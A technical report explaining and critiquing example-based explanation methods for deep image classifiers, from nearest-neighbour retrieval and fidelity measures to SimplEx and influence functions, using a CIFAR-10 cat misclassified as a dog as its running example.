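# Example-based explanations for deep image classifiers: how to produce them and how to test them

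## What an example-based explanation is and what it is for

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. People don't set these numbers by hand and can't simply read the reason for a label from them. An example-based explanation accounts for the label by showing images, which may be photographs from the network's training data or altered copies of the input photograph.

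CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, many of them of cats. Suppose that a network receives one of these photographs, showing a tan cat lying on grass with its ears flat, and outputs "dog". This example is invented, and the report will return to it. The photograph whose label needs explaining is called the query image. Someone who asks why the network output "dog" could get five different kinds of picture in reply.

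Similar examples are training images close to the query image under some similarity measure, usually one based on the network's own computations. Here they might be eight tan dogs and two cats, all lying on grass. A reader would gather that the network groups this cat with dogs, and might suspect that the grass contributes to the grouping.

Influential examples are training images that affected the output. If the network had been trained without them, it would have given this photograph another label, or the same label with less confidence. In our case, they might be a dozen photographs of cats mislabelled "dog".

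Prototypes stand for a whole class. The reader would see a typical dog and a typical cat, or perhaps only a typical muzzle, and could compare the query image with each.

A counterfactual image is close to the query image, but the network puts it in a different class. If the query is a photograph of a dog on grass, a counterfactual could be the same photograph with the ears pricked up, which the network labels "cat". A semi-factual image differs from the query image as much as possible while keeping the same label. If someone moves the dog onto a red sofa in bad light and the network still outputs "dog", the label did not depend on the grass.

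The division comes from Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey restricted to "natural" examples, meaning ones that come straight from the training data. Write $h(x)$ for the label the network gives image $x$. The survey then defines the last two kinds as

$$CF(x) = \arg\min_{x' :\, h(x') \neq h(x)} dist(x, x'), \qquad SF(x) = \arg\max_{x' :\, h(x') = h(x)} dist(x, x'),$$

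where $x'$ ranges over the training images. In words, the counterfactual is the nearest image with a different label and the semi-factual is the farthest image with the same one. The second formula needs some help. Taken literally, it returns the strangest "dog" in the dataset, which would explain very little about our cat. Poché and colleagues therefore ask that a semi-factual also lie near the boundary between the classes, in the direction of the nearest image with a different label.

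Natural examples are real photographs, but they may differ from the query image in many ways at once. The closest training image that the network labels "cat" may well show another cat in another room. Generated images can stay much closer to the query image, but they are not guaranteed to look like real photographs.

### The machinery

A CIFAR-10 image enters the network as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel of a 32 by 32 grid. The network processes them in layers, and each layer combines the numbers from the layer before using its own adjustable numbers, called weights. An image's embedding is the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for it. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the whole process as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where one part of the network, $f$, turns the image into features and another,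 $g$, turns the features into a label.

Which training images a network represents as most similar to a query image depends on the layer, so a claim that it represents two images alike means little unless the layer is named. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) took a photograph of a blue car on a white background and looked up the training images with the closest embeddings at successive layers of one network. At early layers, the closest images were blue and white. At middle layers, they were cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and at the deepest layers they were vehicles in general, some of which looked nothing like the query image.

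To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, researchers often use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0. Their overall size makes no difference.

The network learns from a training set of images with correct labels. For each image, the loss measures how badly the network does. The usual choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives our cat a 90% chance of being a cat, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 20%, the loss is about 1.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step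 in the direction opposite to the gradient. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training.

Most of the methods below use embeddings or gradients. A relevance metric scores how relevant a training image is to a query image, so that one can rank the training set and show the top few. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sorts the major metrics into those that compare images or their embeddings and those that compare gradients. Gradients are appealing because an image's gradient shows which way training on that image moves the weights.

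This report often refers to two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images, and no image belongs to more than one class. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

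### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks why a network classified an image as a dog might want to know which other images the network represents similarly, which training images caused the output, or what change to the image would alter the output.

Similar examples give information about how the network represents images, influential examples about what happened in training, and counterfactual and semi-factual images about the photograph itself. Poché and colleagues observe that people mostly select prototypes without consulting the network. Prototypes selected this way describe the dataset and provide none of these three kinds of information.

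The questions writers most often confuse are those about representation and cause. Dong and colleagues explain the label of a CIFAR-10 cat by retrieving the ten training images whose embeddings are closest to its own. They get ten cats, most with a patch of white fur around the mouth or chest. They then describe such images as training examples that "influence" the prediction. Looking up neighbours shows that the network represents the images alike, but it does not show influence, because it does not test what the network would have predicted without those images in its training set.

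To see how far apart the two can come, suppose that the training set contains 300 nearly identical photographs of one tan dog on grass. Any of them might be the closest training image to our cat. Now delete that image and train again. The other 299 teach the same lesson, and the network still outputs "dog". So a training image can be as similar to the query image as one likes and have almost no influence on its label. (Deleting all 300 might be another matter. Influence belongs to groups of images as well as to single ones.)

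In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) took 500 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each image, they removed its 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours from the training set and trained a new network from scratch. The predicted label changed in 1% of cases or fewer on MNIST and in roughly 19% to 23% on CIFAR-10. Chance is a likelier explanation for the CIFAR-10 changes than the neighbours' influence. Removing twenty neighbours changed no more labels than removing one, and it is hard to believe that deleting a single photograph out of 50,000 changes a fifth of all labels. The average loss on the CIFAR-10 query images also fell after the removals, when it should have risen if the neighbours had been supporting the correct label. Two networks trained on the same data often disagree about hard images, and Yadav and Chaudhuri report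 no run in which they retrained with nothing removed. Their experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the neighbours caused the labels, though it cannot rule out a small effect.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Datamodels*, because they averaged over many networks, which reduced the effect of chance. They trained networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a simple formula that predicts the output for a given test image from which training images were included. For each of 300 test images, they then used the formula to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make newly trained networks misclassify the test image, on average. Removing fewer than 40 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images. They also tried choosing the images to remove in other ways, such as taking those closest to the test image in the representation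 space of a pre-trained network. The best of these alternatives required more than 600 removals for the same result.

Despite that large gap, similarity and influence are related. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the most weight in their formula tended to resemble the test image. This does not imply that the training images most similar to a test image are influential.

Both of these papers use "counterfactual" for the effect of removing training images, whereas a counterfactual image is an altered version of the photograph, made without changing the training set or the network.

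### Where the idea comes from

The practice of explaining a decision by showing similar examples comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that gained a following in medicine. A case-based program solves a new problem by looking up old ones. Aamodt and Plaza, whose 1994 account Poché and colleagues follow, break the process into four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain whatever may help next time. If such a program recommends a treatment because it worked for an earlier patient, then showing that patient's file is a good explanation, because the program did base its recommendation on it.

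In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed to explain other kinds of model in this way. For a neural network, they proposed finding the training cases closest to the new one, measuring distance in the last layer before the output. Later writers call the pairing of a network with a case-based program a twin system. The twin borrows only the retrieval step from case-based reasoning, because an ordinary network does not look up cases to make a prediction. The training photographs shaped its weights during training, but it does not consult them when it classifies our cat. Hanawa and colleagues give the standard form of a similarity-based explanation: this image is a cat because similar images from the past were also cats. The "because" is true by design in case-based reasoning, where the answer comes from the retrieved cases, but it needs evidence when the prediction comes from a neural network.

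### What examples are for, and how to judge them

Engineers can use example-based explanations to debug a classifier, for instance by finding mislabelled images. Scientists may want to understand how the network sorts images. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about mock-ups of AI assistants for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. The aims they discuss for users include calibrating trust, detecting bias, settling a disagreement with the system and learning from it. Calibrating trust means relying on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong, rather than trusting it more overall.

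Explanations with different aims need different standards, and the literature uses three main ones. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes or how it came to compute it. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is the degree to which the explanation helps people do better at a task, such as catching errors or learning to sort the images themselves. Researchers can test much of faithfulness on a computer, but they need experiments with people to test usefulness.

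An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the mislabelled cat shows. Suppose that someone explains the label "dog" by choosing ten photographs of tan dogs on grass by colour alone. The examples are plausible but unfaithful, since they would be the same for any other network that output "dog", and they could mislead a user who needs to notice that the label is wrong. Now suppose that the images closest to the query image in the network's last layer are mostly cats. Hanawa and colleagues argue that explanations of this sort, in which an image is a dog because a similar image was a cat, may lead users to ignore a good classifier. That is a fair concern when the label is correct. But a method that always returns convincing examples will also return them when the label is wrong, and in that case a jarring example may be the most valuable one to show because it can alert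 the user to the mistake.

The main alternative to examples is the heatmap, which colours the pixels of the query image according to their importance for the label. If a heatmap highlights the cat's flattened ears, the reader knows that the ears mattered, but not what about them pointed to "dog". Examples show whole images, so the reader has to guess what the images have in common. Poché and colleagues mention two objects that are both red and round, where a person may attribute the match to colour while the model relies on shape. In the study by Jin and colleagues, similar examples were easy to understand but gave people no help in comparing them feature by feature, counterfactual examples could confuse people, and heatmaps and related methods risked creating an illusion of causality. Researchers have also questioned whether heatmaps reflect what networks compute, which is sometimes given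 as a reason to consider examples safer. Poché and colleagues report those doubts, but add that the similarity measures behind example-based explanations are just as open to question.

### Why the experiments use such small pictures

Researchers keep returning to CIFAR-10, though its task has little practical use, because networks train on it quickly. The direct way to find out whether a training image caused an output is to remove the image and train again, many times, because chance affects every training run. Ilyas and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 network to 90% accuracy in 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight. The networks they trained included 300,000 on random halves of the dataset. Nobody can do that with a network that takes weeks to train, so for large classifiers we have very little to check the many estimates of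 influence against.

Small datasets have other limits. MNIST is so easy that it hardly separates good methods from bad ones. When Dong and colleagues let the nearest training images vote on the label, the vote beat the original network on MNIST at every layer but the first. On CIFAR-10 it matched the network at only two layers out of twenty. CIFAR-10 is harder, but its ten classes are broad and do not overlap, so success there is weak evidence that a method will work for classifiers that must separate one species of warbler from another, or a harmless mole from a dangerous one. CIFAR-10 is also poorly suited to testing whether explanations are useful. Its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a reader often cannot make out the details an explanation depends on, such as ears or fur, and when an image is clear, the reader already knows what it shows.

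## Retrieving the training images a network treats as similar

To find similar examples for the cat that the network labelled "dog", we freeze the trained network's weights and choose a layer. We run all 50,000 training images through the network and store the embedding that this layer computes for each one, then do the same for the cat. We rank the training images by how close their embeddings are to the cat's and show the nearest $k$, perhaps ten.

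We can also predict a label from these images by taking the most common label among them. If seven of the ten are labelled "dog" and three "cat", the prediction is "dog". This is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), a method much older than deep learning, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. Someone who only wants to see the images could skip this step, but it makes the explanation testable, because we can compare the predicted label with the network's.

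Dong and colleagues call this procedure EBE-DNN. They describe its result as an example attribution, which is a set of weights on the training images that add up to the prediction:

$$\hat{p}_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$, and $\hat{p}_c(x)$ is the support for class $c$. Each of the $k$ nearest images gets weight $1/k$, and every other image gets zero. In our example, "dog" has support 0.7. The advantage is that only ten of the 50,000 training images affect the support, so a person can look at all of them.

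### Choosing the layer

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes. They then ran the procedure at each of the network's 20 convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), using cosine similarity and several values of $k$. They wrongly describe CIFAR-10 as greyscale images of 36 by 36 pixels, but this is probably only an error in the text, because they later discuss the colours of the retrieved cars.

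On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but at layer 15 its accuracy dropped sharply and the neighbours came from several classes. On the two easier datasets, the middle layers gave the most accurate votes. Deeper layers are therefore not always better, and anyone using the method has to try the layers out. The value of $k$ mattered less. Dong and colleagues recommend $k = 10$ for CIFAR-10, as a compromise between accuracy and the number of pictures a person must look at.

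The layer with the most accurate vote may not give the most instructive pictures, since the deepest layers matched the blue car with some vehicles that looked nothing like it. Dong and colleagues took their main illustrations, including the ten cats, from layer 14, but the vote was about as accurate as the network only at two other layers. It would be better to test the layer whose images one intends to show.

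Readers can also over-interpret the retrieved images. Dong and colleagues take the triangular ears on all ten retrieved cats as a sign that ear shape is important, but nearly all cats have triangular ears, so almost any ten cats would show them. The same objection applies to the visible tyres on their ten cars. To find out whether ears mattered, one would have to alter the ears, or at least check that cats with hidden ears rank lower.

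### Accuracy and fidelity

Dong and colleagues conclude that their method gives a transparent view of how the network decides. Their quantitative evidence is that the vote is about as accurate as the network, but accuracy only compares the vote with the correct labels. The relevant measure for an explanation of the network is fidelity, the share of images on which the vote gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

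Equal accuracy leaves a good deal of room for disagreement. Suppose that the network and the vote are each 90% accurate on 10,000 test images, so that each makes 1,000 errors. If they make the same errors, they agree on every image. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 2,000 images and fidelity is only 80%. In general, for a network with accuracy $a$ and a vote with accuracy $b$,

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

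On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at nearly every layer. Given the upper limit, this is a defect in an explanation of the network, although it is an improvement for classifying digits. The vote can only be more accurate if it disagrees with the network on some images, and on those images the neighbours support a label that the network did not give.

A model that closely imitates a network can also be less accurate than the network itself. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a simple linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model scored about 0.92 for its match with the network, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

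Measuring fidelity would have cost Dong and colleagues almost nothing, since they had both sets of labels. One number is not enough, though. Users most need an explanation when the network is wrong, and errors are rare enough to disappear in an average. Take the 90% accurate network again and suppose that the vote agrees with it on 95% of images. If the 500 disagreements all fall among the network's 1,000 errors, then fidelity on the errors is 50%. It makes sense to report that figure separately. (Readers who compare papers should also check the definition. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for instance, defines fidelity as an average loss, so that lower is better.)

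### What a matching vote shows

*DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) measured fidelity by counting how often a vote among the 30 nearest training images gave the network's label. The paper found the neighbours using the embedding just before the final layer, and tested three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. For the deepest networks, agreement approached 100% by the end of training. This is much better evidence of fidelity than equal accuracy, and it suggests that a neighbour vote at the last embedding will rarely contradict a good network's label.

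Cohen and colleagues go further and claim that the network's predictions are based on a nearest-neighbour search, but their own results count against this. They also trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, on the same embeddings. Both agreed with the network at very high rates, although neither searches for neighbours. High agreement therefore does not show that the network performs a neighbour search, any more than it shows that the network is a support vector machine.

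A more likely explanation is that a well-trained network has gathered each class into its own cluster by the last embedding, so almost any sensible rule will label the clusters the same way. This fits their finding that the neighbour vote and the network agreed less often on test images when the network was trained on random labels, which it could only memorise.

Even perfect agreement between a k-NN classifier and the network would not show how the network reached its answers. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) shows how to rewrite a k-NN classifier as a three-layer neural network with exactly the same boundary between classes. The k-NN classifier looks up stored points and counts their labels, while the rewritten version computes sums and maxima, but we could not tell from their outputs which was which.

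We do know what an ordinary classifier does after its last embedding $h$. It computes a score for each class,

$$s = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are weights fixed in training, and it outputs the class with the highest score. No training image appears in this formula. Still, the formula gives near neighbours some meaning. If a training image has embedding $h'$, then

$$\|(Wh' + b) - (Wh + b)\| \le \|W\|\,\|h' - h\|,$$

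where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any list of numbers. When two embeddings are close enough, the network must give the two images nearly the same scores. That is a modest claim, but it is about the network's own computation and it is true.

The claim is weaker for earlier layers and for measures other than Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity ignores length, so $3h$ counts as a perfect match for $h$, although $W$ turns it into scores three times as large. The top class will usually be the same, but the network may be far more certain of it. When images are compared at an early layer, the layers that follow can magnify a small difference enough to give the two images different labels. A simple precaution is to print the network's own label under each retrieved image, next to the dataset label.

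### Choosing the distance, the weights and the number of neighbours

Measuring distance between raw pixels would not involve the network. The twin systems of Caruana and colleagues used Euclidean distance between embeddings. Poché and colleagues describe another method, COLE, which makes a heatmap for every image and then looks for images with similar heatmaps. Two images then count as similar if the same features contributed to their labels, provided that the heatmaps are accurate. No distance measure has emerged as the best, and researchers have devised automatic tests to reject bad ones.

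The choice of weights can also change which class wins the vote. Suppose that the five nearest neighbours of our cat are two cats with similarities of 0.95 and 0.93 and three dogs with similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The dogs win if each neighbour has one vote, but the cats win by 1.88 to 1.73 if each vote is weighted by similarity. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compares four rules for weighting neighbours. The table applies those rules and summed similarity to this example. In the formulas, $s$ is a neighbour's similarity and $r$ is its rank, with 1 for the nearest.

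| Rule | Weight of each neighbour | Cat | Dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $1$ | 2 | 3 | dog |
| Summed similarity | $s$ | 1.88 | 1.73 | cat |
| Distance voting | $e^{-(1-s)}$ | 1.88 | 1.96 | dog |
| Softmax voting | $e^{s/0.07}$, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | cat |
| Rank voting | $1/(2+r)$ | 0.58 | 0.51 | cat |

Suppose the five retrieved images are two very close cats and three distant dogs. A majority vote supports "dog", while softmax voting makes the support for "cat" look overwhelming. Someone who chose the voting rule after seeing the network's output could nearly always find one that agrees with it. To avoid this, the rule should be fixed beforehand by measuring fidelity on held-out images. The explanation should also show the similarities next to the images, because neither label tells the reader that the cats are close and the dogs distant.

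Geirhos and colleagues tested their rules on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The single nearest neighbour gave the correct label for 81.1% of test photographs, a plurality vote for 83.2% and rank voting for 83.6%, so the choice of rule made little difference to average accuracy. It mattered more as $k$ grew. With plurality, distance and softmax voting, accuracy eventually fell, because distant neighbours are less reliable and these rules gave them too much weight. With rank voting, it levelled off. For an explanation, $k$ should be smaller than these accuracy results alone would suggest, because few readers will study 75 photographs to understand one label.

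### Searching every layer

A nearest-neighbour search always returns $k$ images, however little they resemble the query image. Show a letter of the alphabet to a network trained on digits and the search will return ten digits. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a classifier that uses neighbours to detect this situation. It finds the 75 nearest training images at every layer of a trained network. For each possible label $j$, it then counts the neighbours that have some other label:

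$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of labels found at layer $\lambda$. Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of the label. To judge whether a count is high, they compare it with the counts for several hundred labelled images kept out of training, the calibration set. The score $p_j$ is the share of calibration images whose correct label has a nonconformity at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and this highest score is the prediction's credibility.

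Suppose the network has four layers, so our cat has 300 neighbours, of which 120 are dogs, 100 are cats and 80 belong to other classes. The nonconformity is 180 for "dog" and 200 for "cat". If 30 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 180, and 15 have at least 200, the scores are 0.04 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". The classifier outputs "dog" with a credibility of 0.04, which means that 96% of the calibration images had better support for their labels.

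Papernot and McDaniel also report a "confidence", which is one minus the second-highest score. Here it is 0.98, but only because the training images support "cat" even less than they support "dog", so a user who saw only the confidence would be badly misled.

As intended, credibility was low on images unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to a network trained on MNIST digits, the network's own top probability averaged 33%, while credibility averaged 6%. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 52% and 15%. Across three datasets, the new classifier's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's, but this comparison again does not show how often the two gave the same label.

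Searching several layers can also help locate where a mistake arises. Papernot and McDaniel altered images to fool the network, using changes too small for people to notice. At early layers, many of the altered images still had neighbours from the correct class, while neighbours from the wrong class predominated at later layers. But an attacker who knows about the search can get round it. When Papernot and McDaniel aimed their alterations at the first layer they searched, they changed the prediction for 70% of the house numbers, often by visibly redrawing the digit.

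Papernot and McDaniel's best-known illustration is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a network trained on ImageNet labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented this as an example of racial bias. The ten nearest training images within the class "basketball" showed seven black and three white players, typically with a ball in the air. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball had contributed to the label. When they cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket".

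The evidence here comes from the crop, since the neighbours only helped choose what to crop. Cropping changed the framing as well as removing the ball, so the conjecture is plausible but not proven. The search also covered only the class the network had predicted. Such a search cannot show that the closest training images belong to a different class, which is often what someone investigating an error wants to know.

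### Writing an image as a mixture of examples

A vote uses the neighbours' labels and discards the rest of the network's output. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, try to account for the output itself. Their method, SimplEx, starts with a set of reference images called the corpus. It looks for weights that rebuild the query image's last embedding $h$ from the embeddings $h_c$ of the corpus images:

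$$\hat{h} = \sum_c w_c h_c, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

choosing the weights that make the leftover distance $r = \|h - \hat{h}\|$ as small as possible. Because the final layer only multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, the same weights also mix the outputs. Say that the cat's embedding is 60% one dog, 30% another dog and 10% a cat, and that the network scores these three images at 4, 2 and −6 for "dog" over "cat". The mixture then scores $0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4$, so it comes out as "dog", and we can see how much each picture contributed.

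Unlike a neighbour vote, SimplEx also provides a check on each explanation. The mixture's scores differ from the network's real scores by at most $\|W\|\,r$, so the mixture nearly reproduces the output when $r$ is small. A large $r$ shows the user that these examples cannot account for the image.

On MNIST, with a corpus of 1,000 images, Crabbé and colleagues found that about five examples were enough for a very close reconstruction. Plain averages of the $k$ nearest neighbours did worse, and got worse still once $k$ grew past a small number, because they had to include irrelevant images that SimplEx could give zero weight.

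The main weakness is that the weights may not be unique. Crabbé and colleagues give a case with three corpus images, where the third embedding lies halfway between the other two, so $h_3 = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$. Then

$$0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 = 0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_3.$$

Both mixtures are exact, but one includes image 2 and the other leaves it out. A corpus with no embeddings that are redundant in this way avoids the problem, but it can contain at most one more image than the embedding has numbers. The method's guarantee also depends on the final layer being linear, so it is lost if the method is applied to an early layer. The weights do not measure how much each image influenced the network, since the user may fill the corpus with images that the network never saw in training. Crabbé and colleagues count this as an advantage, because doctors could ask for explanations in terms of their own patients.

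### Retrieval without an explicit distance

*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid choosing a layer and a distance. For each query image, the method computes a faint pattern, the trigger, that hardly changes the network's output when added to that image. It then adds a dummy class to the network and briefly retrains the network to assign the query image with the trigger to the dummy class while other images keep their labels. Finally, it adds the trigger to every training image and ranks the images by the probability of the dummy class. Images that the network represents much like the query image should rank highest.

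The method works well on noisy query images. Ghosh and colleagues took 200 training images from each of four datasets, including CIFAR-10. They darkened the images or added random noise, then checked whether the search still returned the original image first. Their method ranked the original first more consistently than cosine similarity or Euclidean distance at the layer before the output. All three failed on images altered to fool the network.

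Their evidence that the retrieved images are more similar in meaning is much weaker. They asked two commercial AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, to choose the best of three sets of neighbours. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GPT-4o chose the new method's set for 78.5% of images and Gemini for 91.5%. But according to the printed instructions, they told GPT-4o which set came from the "proposed method", which may have biased it towards that set. Even a blind comparison would have measured only how alike the images look, which concerns plausibility, and not whether the network represents them as similar.

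Ghosh and colleagues' method also depends on the choice of layer more than they suggest. In their main set-up they retrain only the final layer, so the probability of the dummy class still depends on the embedding just before it. Because each query image needs its own retraining, the neighbours strictly belong to a slightly modified copy of the network. That is a large drawback for a method whose clearest advantage is stability under noise.

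### Classifiers that really do look up images

All of these methods attach a search to a network that does not perform one. The alternative is to build a classifier whose decision is the search. Geirhos and colleagues store the embeddings and labels of ImageNet photographs in what they call a visual memory, and they classify a new photograph by letting its nearest stored neighbours vote. There is no other classifier for the vote to match, so the question of fidelity does not arise. The neighbours and their weights produced the label. (Prototype networks also classify by comparison, but with a small number of examples that they learn in training.)

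When a classifier labels an image by a vote among similar stored images, it is easy to find out what a stored image contributes to a prediction by deleting it and repeating the vote. But if the deleted photograph was also used to train the network that computes the embeddings, some of its effect remains. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training the embedding network only on abstract shapes and textures generated by short computer programs. The system then holds real photographs only in its memory, so deleting one removes its effect completely.

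They deleted ImageNet photographs from the memory in this way and found that fewer than 0.6% of the deletions changed the prediction for any test image. The decision rests entirely on the stored images, but a neighbour can contribute to a label without being necessary for it. If ten neighbours split seven to three, for example, deleting one of the seven makes the split six to four at worst, and the label stays the same.

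Keeping real photographs out of the embedding network's training lowers accuracy. With embeddings learned from generated patterns, lookup classified 37.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 68.9% when the embedding network had trained on ImageNet itself. On photographs of flowers it reached 75.2%, beating a network trained on real photographs of places. The loss is much smaller when the embedding network is trained on real photographs. The best simple vote that Geirhos and colleagues report reached 83.6% on ImageNet, and an ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings reached 86.3%. They reached 88.5% by giving the 50 nearest neighbours to Gemini 1.5 Flash and using its answer as the label. However, this gives up the main benefit, because the final decision is then made inside another large network, and nobody can read off how it used the neighbours.

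Lookup also does not explain why the embedding network placed these images close together. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied their errors. For a photograph of a weighing scale, the network represented the metal body, the dial and the hand of the dial as separate things, and it retrieved an image from another class with similar-looking regions. The retrieved image alone did not reveal this, so they had to examine how the network represented each region.

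*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for classifiers that compare raw pixels, without an embedding network. In one example, a classifier labels a handwritten digit as 4 or 9 by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. For one 4, the nearest neighbour is another 4, which gives the correct label but explains little. The smallest change to the digit's 784 pixels that would make a 9 its nearest neighbour is more informative, because it shows which strokes the label depended on.

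## Estimating which training images influenced a prediction

The eight tan dogs closest to our cat may have had nothing to do with its label. To find out whether one of them did, we could delete it, train the network again on the other 49,999 images, and see how the output for the cat changes. Let $\hat\theta$ be the network's weights after training on the whole dataset, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ its weights after training without image $z$. If $L(q,\theta)$ is the loss on the query image $q$, then the leave-one-out influence of $z$ is

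$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) = L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that the loss rises when $z$ is missing, so $z$ supported the label we chose for computing the loss. To explain why the network labelled a cat "dog", we compute the loss with "dog" as the label, and the images with the highest influence are those that contributed most to the mistake. If we use the true label, "cat", we learn which images helped or hindered the correct prediction.

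Computing this for all 50,000 training images is impractical, even on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues trained 40,000 small networks a day, and at that rate one retraining per image would take little more than a day. But one retraining is far too few, because the loss also varies by chance from run to run. Suppose that deleting an image changes the cat's loss by 0.001, while the loss varies by about 0.1 between two runs on identical data. Averaging over $R$ runs shrinks the chance variation by a factor of $\sqrt{R}$, so we need 10,000 runs per image just to reduce it to the size of the effect. That makes 500 million networks, or 34 years of training. I made up the two loss figures, but one image out of 50,000 will usually have a tiny effect, which takes many runs to measure.

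Training data attribution is the family of methods that estimate influence without all this retraining. Most of them descend from one formula.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought an old technique from robust statistics to neural networks. To estimate the effect of deleting a training image, the method calculates how fast the model's optimal parameters change when the image's weight in the training loss is reduced very slightly. It then assumes that they keep changing at that rate until the image is fully removed.

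Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Give image $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Every image already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

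Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The result is

$$H\,\theta'(0) + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta'(0) = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$. It records how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes, or in other words how sharply the loss curves. Moving at this rate for a distance of $-1/n$ gives the change in the weights, and multiplying by the gradient of the query loss gives the change in that loss:

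$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \mathrm{LOO}(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The inverse Hessian is used to estimate how the weights would change if a training image were removed. At the minimum, the loss gradients of all the training images sum to zero. Removing one image makes the sum nonzero, so the weights move until it is zero again. The less the loss curves in a given direction, the farther the weights have to move.

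We can check the formula by hand on a model with a single weight $\theta$, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 2, a change of $-1$. The gradient of the loss on 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change is $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-3) = -0.75$, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

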